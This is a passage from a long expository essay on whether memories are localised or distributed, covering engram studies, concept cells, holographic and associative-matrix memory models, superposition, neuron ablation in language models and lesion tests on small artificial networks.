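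According to the review *Engram neurons*, hardly anyone in the field had expected this to work, because the timing of the cells' activity seemed too precise for artificial stimulation to reproduce. Other groups have since repeated it in several brain regions and with other kinds of learning. *Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* cites a study in which Guskjolen and colleagues used light to recover memories that adult mice had formed in infancy and forgotten. An animal can therefore fail a memory test while the memory trace survives. Lashley's only check for a surviving trace was to measure how quickly a rat relearned.

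These methods tagged every cell that was active over a period of minutes or hours. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, Pouget, Morier and colleagues (2026) used a marker that works only while a cell is active and a blue light is on, so they could tag cells that were active during a period of seconds. In separate groups of 8 to 14 mice, they tagged hippocampal cells that were active before the shocks, during the shocks, while the mouse was frozen with fear, or while it was not frozen. The next day they put the mice in a harmless box and switched the tagged cells on. The mice froze only if the cells had been tagged during the shocks or during freezing.

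Silencing those two sets of cells also reduced freezing in the original box, and silencing the others did not. The shock cells did more than respond to pain, because when mice were shocked too soon after entering the box to learn to fear it, reactivating the cells tagged during that shock had no effect. The share of cells tagged also did not predict how much a mouse froze. Within this patch of hippocampus, which cells the researchers switched on mattered more than how many, the opposite of what mass action predicts.

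### One memory in many regions

In *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, Roy, Park and colleagues (2022) looked for the cells of one fear memory in 247 regions of the mouse brain. They counted active cells in mice that stayed in their home cage, mice that learned to fear a box and mice that returned to it. A region scored highly if learning activated many more cells than staying in the home cage did, and if recall activated about as many as learning. By this measure, 117 regions probably held part of the memory. In another experiment, they checked whether the same cells were active during both learning and recall, and found this more often than expected by chance in 88 regions. The two lists of regions overlapped by about 60 percent.

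To test these candidates directly, Roy and colleagues switched on the tagged cells with light in 12 regions, using 11 mice and 11 controls for each. Mice froze when the cells were stimulated in nine of the regions, including seven that nobody had previously shown to hold part of such a memory. Stimulation did not make mice freeze in the main visual area, the area for the whiskers or one part of the thalamus.

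Even success in this test does not prove that a region stores anything. Stimulating the tagged cells in one part of the hippocampus also raised activity in the amygdala and four other regions, so a small group of cells might trigger recall by activating the rest of the network. To see how the regions work together, Roy and colleagues used a drug to activate tagged cells in several regions at once. Mice froze more with each added region up to three, at which point they froze about as much as in natural recall. Adding a fourth region did not increase freezing. Activating one region was enough for partial recall, so the regions are at least partly redundant.

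### Cells that respond to one person

Doctors sometimes place electrodes in the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single cells in eight such patients who were looking at pictures. One cell responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people, animals or buildings. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. The name looks nothing like the face, so the cell was responding to the person rather than to an image. Researchers now call such cells "concept cells".

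The Aniston cell is very unlikely to be the only one that responds to her. Suppose researchers record from 1,000 cells in a brain area of 100 million cells and show pictures of 100 people. If exactly one cell responded to each person, the chance of finding any of those cells would be about 100 × 1,000 / 100,000,000, or one in a thousand.

Suppose that the researchers find ten cells that each respond to one of the people. They tested 100,000 pairs of cell and person, so the response rate is one in 10,000. At that rate, about 10,000 of the 100 million cells respond to each person. If the patient knows 20,000 people and things, each cell responds to two of them on average, though the experiment was too short to find the second. The true numbers could be lower, because researchers tend to choose people whom the patient knows well.

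Only the second half of this argument applies to the "entity cells" of language models, because researchers can examine every neuron in a network but still test only a small share of the possible subjects.

### Cells that respond to combinations

Other cells don't respond to any one obvious thing. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember a sequence of two objects, then recognise it in one task and recall it in another. Many cells responded to mixtures of object, position and task.

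A test that looks for cells with a clear preference can miss a cell that responds to a combination of object and task. Suppose a cell fires for object A in the recall task and for object B in the recognition task. If both objects are equally common, its average activity is the same in both tasks and for both objects. But someone who knows which object the monkey saw can tell from the cell's activity which task the monkey was doing. Rigotti and colleagues could still decode each aspect of the task from the whole population after removing individual cells' preferences for that aspect.

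Mixed cells also make some computations possible. Let *t* be 1 for recall and 0 for recognition, and let *a* be 1 for object A and 0 for object B. Suppose a later cell should fire when *t* and *a* are equal and stay silent when they differ. No weighted sum of *t* and *a* can achieve this with a threshold, because the two cases where it should fire always have the same combined total as the two where it should not. Adding a mixed cell *m*, which fires only for object A in recall, solves the problem:

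1 − t − a + 2m

This equals 1 when *t* and *a* match and 0 when they differ. The variety of such combinations collapsed on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that they relied on that variety. Rigotti and colleagues did not remove any cells, so this evidence is only correlational. But if mixed cells are common, removing one would be as hard to interpret as removing a polysemantic neuron.

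### The dispute over grandmother cells

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that highly selective cells support localist theories, in which individual cells each code for a particular word, face or object. David Plaut and James McClelland replied in 2010 that his view of distributed codes was too narrow, because these codes can also contain very selective units. They thought localists had the more basic problem of specifying which things get their own unit. For example, a person might need one cell for her grandmother, or one for each of her grandmother's outfits and moods.

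In *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices and complementary learning*, Page (2017) defends a version of the localist view that is harder to refute. He calls a model of face recognition localist if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds more to it than to any other face. A unit may be one cell or a small group of cells. Several units may represent the same face, and each may also respond, more weakly, to other faces.

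Page's main target is a 1996 study by Abbott, Rolls and Tovee, who recorded from 14 face-responsive cells in monkeys. They estimated that *N* cells can distinguish about

3 × 2^(0.4N)

faces with 50 percent accuracy. That is about 9 faces for 4 cells and 110 for 13. With one cell per face, they reasoned, the number of faces should grow only in proportion to the number of cells, so the code had to be distributed. Bowers's answer was that a later stage of processing might still use a local code.

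Page thinks the cells Abbott and colleagues recorded could be local. Suppose a cell stands for Page's great-aunt, who looked like his grandmother. It will respond quite strongly to a picture of his grandmother and weakly to one of a huge wrestler, so its response helps tell those two apart even though the cell stands for neither. Each additional cell adds more information of this kind. Page simulated a localist network using 110 faces, each described by 50 numbers, and reproduced the pattern in the monkey data.

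He is right that the recordings do not rule out a local code, but a very selective cell does not rule out a distributed one either. The code is local if later cells respond only to whichever face cell is most active, and distributed if they use the whole pattern. Recordings from the face cells could be identical in both cases, so an experimenter would have to change the activity of some cells and see what the later ones do.

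### Feldman's compact code

Feldman began his case for a compact code by using arithmetic about vision to argue against the idea of one cell per concept. The visual system registers at least six properties at each point: orientation, brightness, hue, depth, direction of motion and size. If each property has ten values, one cell per combination would require a million cells per point. There are about a million points, so the total would be 10^12 cells, ten times his figure for the whole brain.

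The brain could avoid this if each cell were precise about one property and vague about the others. With *K* properties, *N* values for each and vague cells that cover *D* values at a time, the number of cells needed per point is

T = K × N × (N/D)^(K−1).

With six properties, ten values for each and *D* = 5, this takes 6 × 10 × 2^5 = 1,920 cells instead of a million. But the code can confuse two things that appear together. If a small vertical bar and a large horizontal one share a location, the active cells may fit a small horizontal bar and a large vertical one equally well.

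This confusion is far worse in a hologram-like code. Thinking of one's grandmother at the White House would superimpose two patterns on the same units. Feldman cites a calculation by David Willshaw that a memory of this general type is reliable only if the number of active units per pattern grows with the logarithm of the total, or about 20 in a network of a million. Wiring is another problem. Linking a concept coded by 100 units to 50 other concepts takes 5,000 connections if every unit connects to each concept directly, but only 150 if the 100 units connect through a single intermediate unit.

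Feldman concluded that a concept uses between 3 and 100 units, which also take part in other concepts. He derived this range from such constraints, not by counting cells. The mouse experiments cannot confirm the range because they concern memories of events, but they do support the general idea of a limited group of cells with a specific role. Feldman thought the evidence available by 1986 would have led Lashley to very different conclusions.

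Researchers still disagree about what such a group is. In *Reductionism in Engram Neuroscience*, Mace, O'Sullivan and Wilson (2026) call the engram a hypothetical construct and argue that work on cells alone will not explain memory. They suggest treating an engram as a causal pattern that different cells could carry, rather than as a fixed physical object. They also note that one cell can belong to several groups.

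Lashley's failure to find the maze habit is therefore weak evidence that memories cannot be located. His lesions destroyed every cell in a piece of cortex, regardless of which memories those cells served. Experimenters who chose cells by their activity, or caused a memory to form in cells they had marked, found sparse groups of cells whose loss removes a memory or whose activation brings it back. For at least one kind of fear memory, these groups are spread over several regions. None of the experiments traced a memory to a single cell.

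## Why distributed memories survive damage, and what that predicts for single neurons

In the 1960s, several theorists thought holograms had the property Lashley had described, which was that nobody could cut out a single memory. A hologram is a photographic plate that can show a scene in three dimensions. Holograms do survive damage, but so do much simpler memories that don't use waves, and from these simpler memories we can calculate how much a single neuron should matter.

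### What a hologram records

In an ordinary photograph, each point of the film receives light from one point of the scene, so cutting off a corner of the film removes that corner of the scene. The hologram, which Dennis Gabor invented in the 1940s and lasers later made practical, works differently. A half-silvered mirror splits a laser beam in two. One half, the reference beam, goes straight to the plate. The other lights the object, which scatters it onto the same plate.

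Light is a wave, so at each point of the plate it has a height and a phase, which is its position in the cycle from crest to trough. Call the reference wave R and the wave from the object O. The plate cannot register phase directly. It registers only intensity, the square of the combined height:

|R + O|² = |R|² + |O|² + R∗O + RO∗

The star denotes the same wave with its phase reversed. Suppose R has a height of 1 and O a height of 0.5. The plate records 1.5² = 2.25 if their crests coincide, 0.5² = 0.25 if crests meet troughs, and 1.25 if the waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. Without the reference beam, it would record 0.25 in all three cases. The reference beam turns differences in phase into differences in brightness, which film can record.

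To play the hologram back, someone takes the object away and shines R alone on the developed plate. The light that comes through is R multiplied by the record:

R|R + O|² = R(|R|² + |O|²) + |R|²O + R²O∗

The first term is a dimmed reference beam. In the second, |R|² is the same everywhere on the plate, so the term is O, the wave from the object, multiplied by a constant. Anyone who looks into that wave sees the object where it used to stand. The third term is a distorted extra wave. Cavanagh notes in *Two Classes of Holographic Processes Realizable in the Neural Realm* that the beams can be arranged so that the three waves leave the plate in different directions, which lets the viewer see the object without interference from the other two waves.

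Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, describes a hologram in which light from a second object replaces the plain reference beam. Light from either object then brings back an image of the other, so the hologram acts as an associative memory, where one item cues another. In principle, one plate can store several pairs.

### Why half a plate is enough

A rough object scatters light in every direction, so each point on it sends light to every part of the holographic plate. Each half of the plate therefore records the whole object and can still show all of it after the plate is cut in two.

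The image is less sharp because the plate forms it by adding up waves from all its parts. For each point of the object, these waves reinforce one another at one spot and cancel elsewhere. Waves from a narrower plate cancel less precisely, so the spot is wider. The smallest angle at which two points stay distinct is roughly the wavelength of the light divided by the width of the plate. With a wavelength of 0.0005 millimetres and a plate 50 millimetres wide, two points on an object a metre away must be about 0.01 millimetres apart to stay distinct. Halving the plate's width doubles that distance to 0.02 millimetres. The viewer also loses some angles of view, as with a smaller window.

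Damage to a holographic plate makes the whole scene slightly worse without removing any part of it, provided that light from each object reached the whole plate. If light from one object reached only the left half, destroying that half would destroy the record of that object.

### Pribram's theory of the brain

Lashley had considered something similar. In 1942 he suggested that signals from the senses set up waves in the cortex, and that memories are patterns formed where these waves interfere. He was never satisfied with the idea, because he couldn't say what would produce such waves in brain tissue. Willshaw raises another difficulty for any theory in which continuing electrical activity holds a memory. Memories survive severe epileptic seizures, as well as anaesthesia and cooling that greatly reduce the brain's activity.

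A hologram avoids this second problem, since the plate keeps its record after the light goes off. Willshaw credits the physicist Pieter van Heerden with first comparing holograms to distributed memory, in 1963. Karl Pribram developed the comparison into a theory of the brain from 1966 on. He proposed that signals meeting at the connections between brain cells form interference patterns, and that lasting changes in the tissue preserve those patterns. On this theory, a small lesion would make a whole memory less sharp instead of erasing one part of it, just as a hologram missing a corner still shows the whole image in less detail.

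In *Nonlocality and Localization in the Primate Forebrain*, Pribram (1983) sets out the limits of the theory. He meant it to explain why memory seems distributed, how the brain stores so much, how people form images, and some properties of recall by association. He did not claim that only a hologram could explain these things, or that each memory covers the whole brain. In his theory, the connections between brain systems determine what each system encodes, and the holographic part concerns only the wiring inside a system. Even there, he thought a patchwork of small holograms fitted the evidence better than one large one.

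This resembles Lashley's result for the brightness habit, which depended on a region of the brain but not on any particular centre within it. Closer to Truth's *Pribram's Holonomic Brain Theory* makes the same distinction and adds that Lashley's findings did not show that every region stores the same information.

Pribram also had evidence from single cells. A cell in the visual cortex that responds most strongly to lines at one angle also changes its response with the brightness of the lines and the direction and speed of their movement. The same cell may respond to colour, and even to sounds of a particular frequency. Pribram concluded that such a cell cannot be a detector for one feature, because its output does not show which property changed. This is a good argument against inferring a cell's meaning from the stimulus that excites it most, but it is weak evidence for holograms, because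 any code in which cells take part in several patterns would produce mixed responses.

The waves are the least plausible part of the analogy. A hologram needs light of a single wavelength and a fixed phase relation between the beams. Cavanagh points out that earlier neural versions required nerve impulses to meet the same conditions, and impulses are far too irregular to do so. He proposed using average firing rates instead of the phase of individual impulses, and relying on the brain's fixed wiring to keep the pattern stable. This makes the theory more realistic but removes much of what made it distinctively holographic.

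Freeman and Vitiello's *Dissipation and spontaneous symmetry breaking in brain dynamics* treats Lashley's puzzle as unsolved and proposes that memories are ordered states of a quantum field, based on the electric dipoles of water and other molecules in the brain. Its main evidence is the rapid synchronisation of electrical activity over large areas of cortex. Resistance to lesions, at least, can be explained without such a quantum field.

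### The same resistance without waves

Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model of memory. One of their devices, the associative net, is a grid of input lines crossed by output lines, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, the net turns on each switch where an active input line crosses an active output line. To recall the output pattern, it counts how many active inputs reach each output line through switches that are on, and activates the output lines whose count equals the total number of active inputs.

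Suppose memory A links inputs 1, 2 and 3 to outputs a and b, while memory B links inputs 3, 4 and 5 to outputs b and c. The switch where line 3 crosses line b then serves both memories, so the store is distributed.

| Cue | Count at a | Count at b | Count at c | Recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory A, intact net | 3 | 3 | 1 | a and b (correct) |
| Memory B, intact net | 1 | 3 | 3 | b and c (correct) |
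| Memory A, line 1 destroyed | 2 | 2 | 1 | a and b (correct) |
| Memory A, lines 1 and 2 destroyed | 1 | 1 | 1 | a, b and c (wrong) |

The net survives the loss of one line because the remaining lines still separate the right outputs from the wrong one. The required count must fall with the number of surviving lines, here from 3 to 2. If it stayed at 3, the net would recall nothing.

Willshaw's thesis also explains why this kind of memory doesn't need waves. He began with the Holophone, which his supervisor Christopher Longuet-Higgins had invented as a counterpart of the hologram for sound. It splits a signal into frequencies, amplifies each by an amount that depends on what it has stored, and adds the results. Each step multiplies the signal by a matrix, a table of numbers, and the three matrices can be multiplied together to make one. The Holophone is therefore equivalent to a network with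 one weight for each pair of input and output, except that the weights can't all be set independently. With 1,000 frequencies, 1,000 amplifier settings determine all million weights.

The Holophone recalled segments of random noise poorly. The associative net came close to the theoretical limit on storage if its messages were highly redundant. It could also work with damaged parts or a slightly wrong cue, but only if it stored less.

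So resistance to lesions is not evidence for holography, because networks that aren't holographic have it too. A better test would look for something that holograms can do and the associative net cannot, such as recognising a pattern that has moved sideways. Some holograms can do this, but in the net a shifted pattern arrives on different lines and reaches different switches. Lashley found that rats recognised figures that fell on new parts of the eye, and this result is closer to a test of holography than his lesion results are. But other networks can also be built to recognise shifted patterns.

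### How a matrix memory holds several patterns

The arithmetic is easiest for a memory whose weights can take any value. Kohonen (1972) describes such a memory as a field of elements that link the signals of a key, or cue, to those of the stored data. Anderson and Silverstein (1978), in *Reply to Grossberg*, give an example in which two neurons store the patterns (1, −1) and (1, 1).

The first pattern, (1, −1), adds 0.02 to the weight from each neuron to itself and −0.02 to the weights between the two neurons. The second, (1, 1), is slightly weaker and adds 0.015 to every weight. The totals are 0.035 for the weights from each neuron to itself and −0.005 for the weights between them, and none of the four belongs to just one pattern. Multiplying the matrix by either pattern still gives that pattern at a smaller scale, (0.04, −0.04) for the first and (0.03, 0.03) for the second.

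Anderson and Silverstein therefore treat the pattern of activity over all the neurons as the basic unit of their theory. But overlapping storage does not guarantee resistance to damage, which comes from having many more neurons than the stored patterns need. A memory with only two neurons cannot withstand the loss of one. If neuron 1 falls silent, the cue (1, 1) becomes (0, 1), and the matrix returns (−0.005, 0.035). These signs are the reverse of the stronger pattern's, so the memory of (1, 1) is lost.

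### The arithmetic of lesions

To see how many, take a memory with N inputs and K stored pairs. Each pair consists of an input pattern x and an output pattern y, and every entry in both is +1 or −1, chosen at random. The memory is the sum

M = Σ y xᵀ

over all K pairs. The product y xᵀ is a table that contains, for each output and each input, the product of their two values. Storing a pair means adding its table to the weights.

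Now present the first input pattern, x₁. The memory returns

M x₁ = y₁(x₁ · x₁) + Σ yₖ(xₖ · x₁),

where the sum runs over the other K − 1 pairs. The dot means multiplying two patterns entry by entry and adding up the products. A pattern's dot product with itself is N, because every entry contributes 1. So the first term is the correct output, N times over. This is the signal.

The second term is noise from the other memories. The dot product of two unrelated patterns adds N random values of +1 and −1, which mostly cancel. Its average is 0, its variance is N and its typical size is √N. Adding K − 1 such terms gives a variance of N(K − 1), so the typical size of the noise is √(N(K − 1)). The ratio of signal to noise is

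N / √(N(K − 1)) = √(N/(K − 1)).

If a lesion destroys a fraction p of the inputs, (1 − p)N are left, and the ratio falls to

√((1 − p)N/(K − 1)).

An output is wrong when the noise is larger than the signal and has the opposite sign. The last column of the table shows the estimated error rate for a memory with 1,000 inputs and 50 stored pairs, assuming the noise is normally distributed.

| Inputs lost | Signal-to-noise ratio | Wrong outputs per million |
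|---|---|---|
| None | 4.52 | 3 |
| 1 input | 4.52 | 3 |
| 20% | 4.04 | 27 |
| 50% | 3.19 | 710 |
| 90% | 1.43 | 77,000 |

Losing one input lowers the ratio by 0.05 percent. With half of the inputs gone, fewer than one output in a thousand is wrong. It doesn't matter which half is lost, because every input contributes the same amount of signal.

In this range, wrong outputs roughly triple with each further tenth of the inputs lost, while the errors of Lashley and Wiley's rats roughly doubled with each further tenth of the cortex destroyed. A simple network can therefore reproduce the general form of mass action. This is not evidence that rats use a matrix memory, because a rat's wrong turn while learning a maze is very different from a network's wrong output, and other choices of N and K would change the slope.

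The formula also shows that a memory becomes less resistant to damage as it stores more pairs. Losing half the inputs does as much harm as storing 99 pairs instead of 50, because both double (K − 1)/N. With 200 pairs, the intact memory gets more than 1 percent of its outputs wrong, and losing half the inputs raises this to between 5 and 6 percent. A network that training has filled close to its capacity should therefore be more fragile than the 50-pair example suggests.

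Related concepts are harder to keep apart than random ones. Suppose one of the other 49 input patterns agrees with the cue in three quarters of its entries. Its dot product with the cue is 500, compared with a typical magnitude of about 32 for an unrelated pattern. Wherever the two memories call for different outputs, the similar pattern cancels half of the signal. About 1 percent of those outputs are wrong in the intact memory, and about 5 percent are wrong after half the inputs are lost. In a network, such damage might first appear as confusion between similar concepts, and an experimenter who tested only very different ones would miss it.

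Damage can also help distinguish overlapping storage from separate copies. W. W. Norton describes a "redundancy hypothesis", in which the brain stores each memory in several places. Suppose each memory has three copies, scattered at random, and a lesion destroys half the storage places. One memory in eight loses all three copies and disappears, while the rest remain intact. In the matrix memory, the same lesion makes every memory somewhat less reliable. Testing many memories after a single lesion could reveal the difference, and this is much easier in a network than in a rat.

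### Superposition

These memories store patterns in their weights, whereas superposition, the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, concerns activations. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions for them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were usually present together, the network kept the two most important ones, gave each its own number and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all five, as directions to the corners of a pentagon.

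The pentagon works because of the angles. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, reading the five directions gives

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31.

Subtracting a little more than 0.31 from each reading and replacing negative results with zero leaves only feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are present together, the readings are

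0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50,

and the same rule reports feature 2, which is absent, and misses the two that are there. If each feature is present a tenth of the time, independently of the others, any given pair will coincide in only one input in a hundred. The network accepts occasional mistakes in exchange for storing more features.

In a space with N dimensions, only N directions can be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly so grows exponentially with N, so larger layers can fit far more of them. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was "very unclear" how much of their result would carry over to real networks.

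Later work has examined both the mathematics and larger networks. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved when a network of this type can tell exactly which features are present. They also use a known lower limit on how well *n* directions in *N* dimensions can avoid one another. Two of the directions must have a dot product, positive or negative, of at least

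√((n − N)/(N(n − 1))).

For 10,000 features and 1,000 neurons, this is 0.03. Suppose a set of directions achieved this limit. With *k* features present at full strength, the readout for an absent feature would be at most 0.03*k*, and the readout for a present one would be at least 1 − 0.03(*k* − 1). These ranges don't overlap when up to 17 features are present, whichever ones they are.

That guarantee covers the worst possible combination. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that for random combinations, the number of features a layer can handle at once grows almost in proportion to the number of neurons. Their proofs assume that features are either on or off. They also note that some features in real networks have a more complicated shape than a single direction.

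In *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*, Bricken (2025) studied a small language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split the model's activity into separate features. He found a feature direction for Arabic script, and fixing this feature at a high value made the model produce Arabic text.

### How much of a feature one neuron carries

Suppose that a feature is a direction *d*, with one weight *dᵢ* for each neuron *i*, and that the direction has a length of 1, meaning that the squares of the weights add up to 1. When the feature is present with strength 1 and no other feature is active, each neuron's activation equals its weight. The rest of the network reads the feature by multiplying every activation by the same weight and adding the results:

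d₁² + d₂² + … + d_N² = 1.

Setting neuron *i* to zero removes one term from this sum, so the loss is exactly *dᵢ²*. If the direction is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, each weight is about 0.032 and each neuron contributes 0.1 percent of the readout. A neuron with a weight of 0.9 contributes 81 percent.

| Direction, in a layer of 1,000 neurons | Loss from the most important neuron | Loss from the ten most important | Loss from a random fifth of the neurons |
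|---|---|---|---|
| Even over all 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 20% every time |
| Even over 10 neurons | 10% | 100% | 20% on average, usually between 0 and 40% |
| One weight of 0.9, the others even | 81% | 81.2% | 20% on average, but about 4% in four cases out of five and 85% in the fifth |

The last column shows that the average loss from random lesions depends only on how many neurons the experimenter removes, even when one neuron carries most of the feature. A correlation between the loss and the number of neurons removed is therefore poor evidence that a code is spread out. The three codes differ instead in how much the loss varies between lesions of equal size. The loss also varied a great deal among Lashley's rats with lesions of nearly equal size.

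The type of ablation also matters. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3, as Yona and colleagues did with the Obama neuron, changes its contribution from *dᵢ²* to −3*dᵢ²*. The readout falls by 4*dᵢ²*, so a neuron that carries only a quarter of the feature can bring the readout to zero. The collapse in recall about Obama could therefore occur even if the neuron carries well under half of what the network uses.

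A neuron can matter a great deal to the network even if it contributes very little to any one concept. If 10,000 feature directions cover 1,000 neurons evenly, an arrangement mathematicians call a tight frame, each neuron's shares of the features add up to ten whole features. That total may consist of 0.1 percent of each of the 10,000 features.

This calculation is a simplification because a later layer may read the feature with different weights from those that wrote it. Each neuron's share is then proportional to the product of its two weights, and can even be negative. Later layers may also be unaffected by a small loss or amplify one that crosses a threshold. So *dᵢ²* measures how much the ablation removes from the readout, which may differ from its effect on the network's answers.

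### Where superposition differs from a hologram

In an ideal hologram, every part of the plate helps record every part of the scene. The equivalent neural code would spread each feature's direction evenly over all the neurons. Superposition requires features to be sparse, meaning that few are present at once, but each feature may still involve only a few neurons.

The effect can be very different in the pentagon. Suppose its two numbers are the activations of two neurons, and feature 1 has weights of 1 and 0. Removing the first neuron eliminates feature 1 and reduces the readout of two other features by 65 percent each and of the remaining two by 10 percent each. An experimenter who ablated this neuron would correctly identify it as essential to feature 1, but would miss its other roles if they tested too few features, as with the neuron for cats and cars.

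Sparse distributed memory, which Bricken discusses, is another memory between the two extremes. Pentti Kanerva proposed it as a model of the brain. It gives each pattern an address and stores the pattern only in neurons whose own addresses are close to that address. Each neuron adds up the patterns it receives, and recall combines the contents of the neurons near the cue. Each neuron may hold several patterns, but destroying the neurons near one address would erase the pattern stored there and leave distant ones intact. Bricken shows that attention, the operation language models use to select information from earlier in a text, approximates this memory. That does not show that a model's individual neurons work the same way.

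Features in the same network may also differ in how many neurons they are spread across. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, because they seldom interfere with one another, while frequent ones may need directions with less interference. Such a direction can still run across many neurons, but if it aligns with a single neuron, ablation could work well for common concepts and badly for rare ones.

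### Five predictions

The following predictions apply to a network that spreads each concept roughly evenly over many neurons, as the hologram and the matrix memory do. Some could fail in a network that uses superposition, because its directions may be concentrated in a few neurons.

1. **Ablating any single neuron does little to any concept.** With an even spread over 1,000 neurons, the expected loss is 0.1 percent of the readout. The prediction fails if setting one neuron to zero, or to its average, removes most of the network's ability to handle a concept. Reversing and enlarging the activation is too harsh a test.

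2. **Damage follows the number of neurons removed, whichever they are.** Random sets of equal size should do nearly equal harm to a given concept, and a carefully chosen set should do little more. The prediction fails if ten chosen neurons abolish a concept that survives the loss of almost any other ten. This test can also expose a redundant code, which single ablations miss.

3. **A neuron's selectivity does not predict its importance.** In a matrix memory with 1,000 inputs and ten random patterns, about ten inputs will by chance be +1 for one pattern and −1 for the other nine. Each looks like a dedicated detector, yet it carries only a thousandth of the signal for its favourite pattern, the same as every other input. The prediction fails if the neurons most selective for a concept reliably do the most damage to that concept when an experimenter removes them, compared with equally active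 neurons that are less selective.

4. **Attribution spreads the credit thinly.** With an even spread over 1,000 neurons, the ten highest-ranked should share about 1 percent of the credit. The prediction fails if a handful receive most of it and ablation confirms that they matter. This adds to the first prediction only in deep networks, where attribution and ablation can differ.

5. **A direction over many neurons still recovers the concept.** The weighted sum should identify the concept in new inputs far better than the best single neuron does, and it should keep working after the loss of many neurons. The prediction fails if no such direction beats the best neuron, or if removing a few neurons ruins the readout. To show that the network itself uses the direction, an experimenter must also change the activity along it and see whether the output changes as expected.

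## Lesion tests on systems whose workings are known

Conclusions drawn from brain lesions are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of where the brain stores a memory. With an artificial system, an experimenter can compare the conclusion with the wiring. Researchers have done this with small networks and with a simulation of the chip in an early games console. Lesions often identified the parts that a task depended on, but they were a poor guide to what those parts did. Removing one part at a time also missed parts whose job another part could do.

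### One network, two verdicts

In 1978 the psychologist C. C. Wood published "Variations on a theme by Lashley", in which he lesioned a simulated memory. He used the network of James Anderson, Jack Silverstein and colleagues, which is related to the matrix memory. With some sets of patterns, the harm depended on how many neurons Wood removed and hardly at all on which ones, as Lashley's principles predict. With other sets, removing a particular neuron impaired one discrimination and spared the rest, which looks like localisation.

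Within a single network, the location of a lesion can matter for some memories and not for others. Suppose a network with eight inputs stores four patterns. A and B differ at inputs 1 to 4, while C and D differ only at input 8. Removing any one of inputs 1 to 4 leaves three differences between A and B, so the network can still tell them apart. Removing input 8 makes the cues for C and D identical, so no set of weights could separate them. Yet the network stores all four patterns by the same rule, and each pattern affects the weights from all eight inputs.

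The lesion shows that the network needs input 8 to tell C from D, but the other seven inputs also help to recall C, so the lesion does not show that input 8 holds the memory of C. P. Dean objected to Wood's interpretation in the same journal in 1980, and Wood replied. The network was a very rough model of a brain, and Anderson and Silverstein themselves called its approximations oversimplifications.

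Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, attributes the selective losses to the small size of such networks, in which single neurons act as "modules" in their own right. To check for this, he compares what one connection contributes to a neuron's input with the neuron's total input. Positive and negative contributions partly cancel, so a single contribution can be larger than the total. If the contributions are 5, 4 and −8, the total is 1, and removing the last connection changes it to 9. Many contributions were larger than the total in a network with 30 hidden units (the neurons between input and output), but very few were in a network with 100 hidden units trained on the same task. Bullinaria found that avoiding such effects can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units the task requires.

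These selective losses are an artefact if the small network serves as a model of the brain, but they are real features of the network itself. A large network could behave in the same way if training has filled it close to capacity.

Even Bullinaria's larger network lost some kinds of knowledge before others. He trained it on regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and irregular ones, which did not, and presented some items 20 times as often as others. When he removed connections at random, the rare and irregular items tended to fail first. The network had learned these items less firmly, so less damage caused errors on them. Their location in the network cannot explain the order, because the damage was random.

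An ablation that removes a network's knowledge of a small town but not of Paris may therefore have weakened both equally. A fairer control would be a concept the network knows roughly as well as the one being tested.

### What a double dissociation reveals

Neuropsychologists have traditionally looked for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task 1 but not task 2, while another lesion does the reverse. A difference in difficulty between the tasks cannot easily explain both results, so many researchers have taken the pattern as evidence that the tasks use separate parts of the system. Bullinaria found that the pattern can also occur without separate parts, when one set of items is irregular but common and the other is regular but rare.

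Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, asked whether such patterns reflect anything inside a network. They trained 20 networks, each with 16 hidden units, to copy strings of eight binary digits. But if the first four digits were all 0 or all 1, the network had to flip the last three digits of the string. For example, the correct output for 00001010 is 00001101.

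They then removed each hidden unit in turn. On average, about five of the 16 removals mainly harmed the exceptions and about four mainly harmed the ordinary strings. The rest harmed both about equally or harmed neither. Nobody had built separate parts for the rule and the exception into these networks, so the specialisation must have come from training.

For one network, Medler and colleagues compared these losses with what each unit responded to. The lesions gave a good picture of the units' roles. Ten units encoded single digits, and removing them mostly harmed performance on the ordinary strings. Three encoded the exceptions, and removing them harmed performance on those. The remaining three had no pattern the researchers could interpret, and removing them did little harm.

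Lesion tests did less well in a network with nine hidden units that had learned to classify and judge logical arguments. Removing unit 5 caused 96 errors on each of two types of "if … then" argument and none on other types. Removing unit 6 caused 192 errors on "not both" arguments and none on the others. Unit 5 also responded to "not both" arguments, but an experimenter would conclude from the double dissociation in errors that unit 5 handles "if … then" and unit 6 handles "not both".

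Medler and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone would have given them the wrong idea of the network's structure. Whether they are right depends on how the output units used unit 5's response to "not both" arguments, and their recordings show only when the unit was active. If the output units ignored this response, the lesion correctly showed the unit's role, but if another unit supplied the same information, the lesion left part of that role hidden. Removing unit 5 together with other units could have distinguished these possibilities.

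### The Donkey Kong transistor

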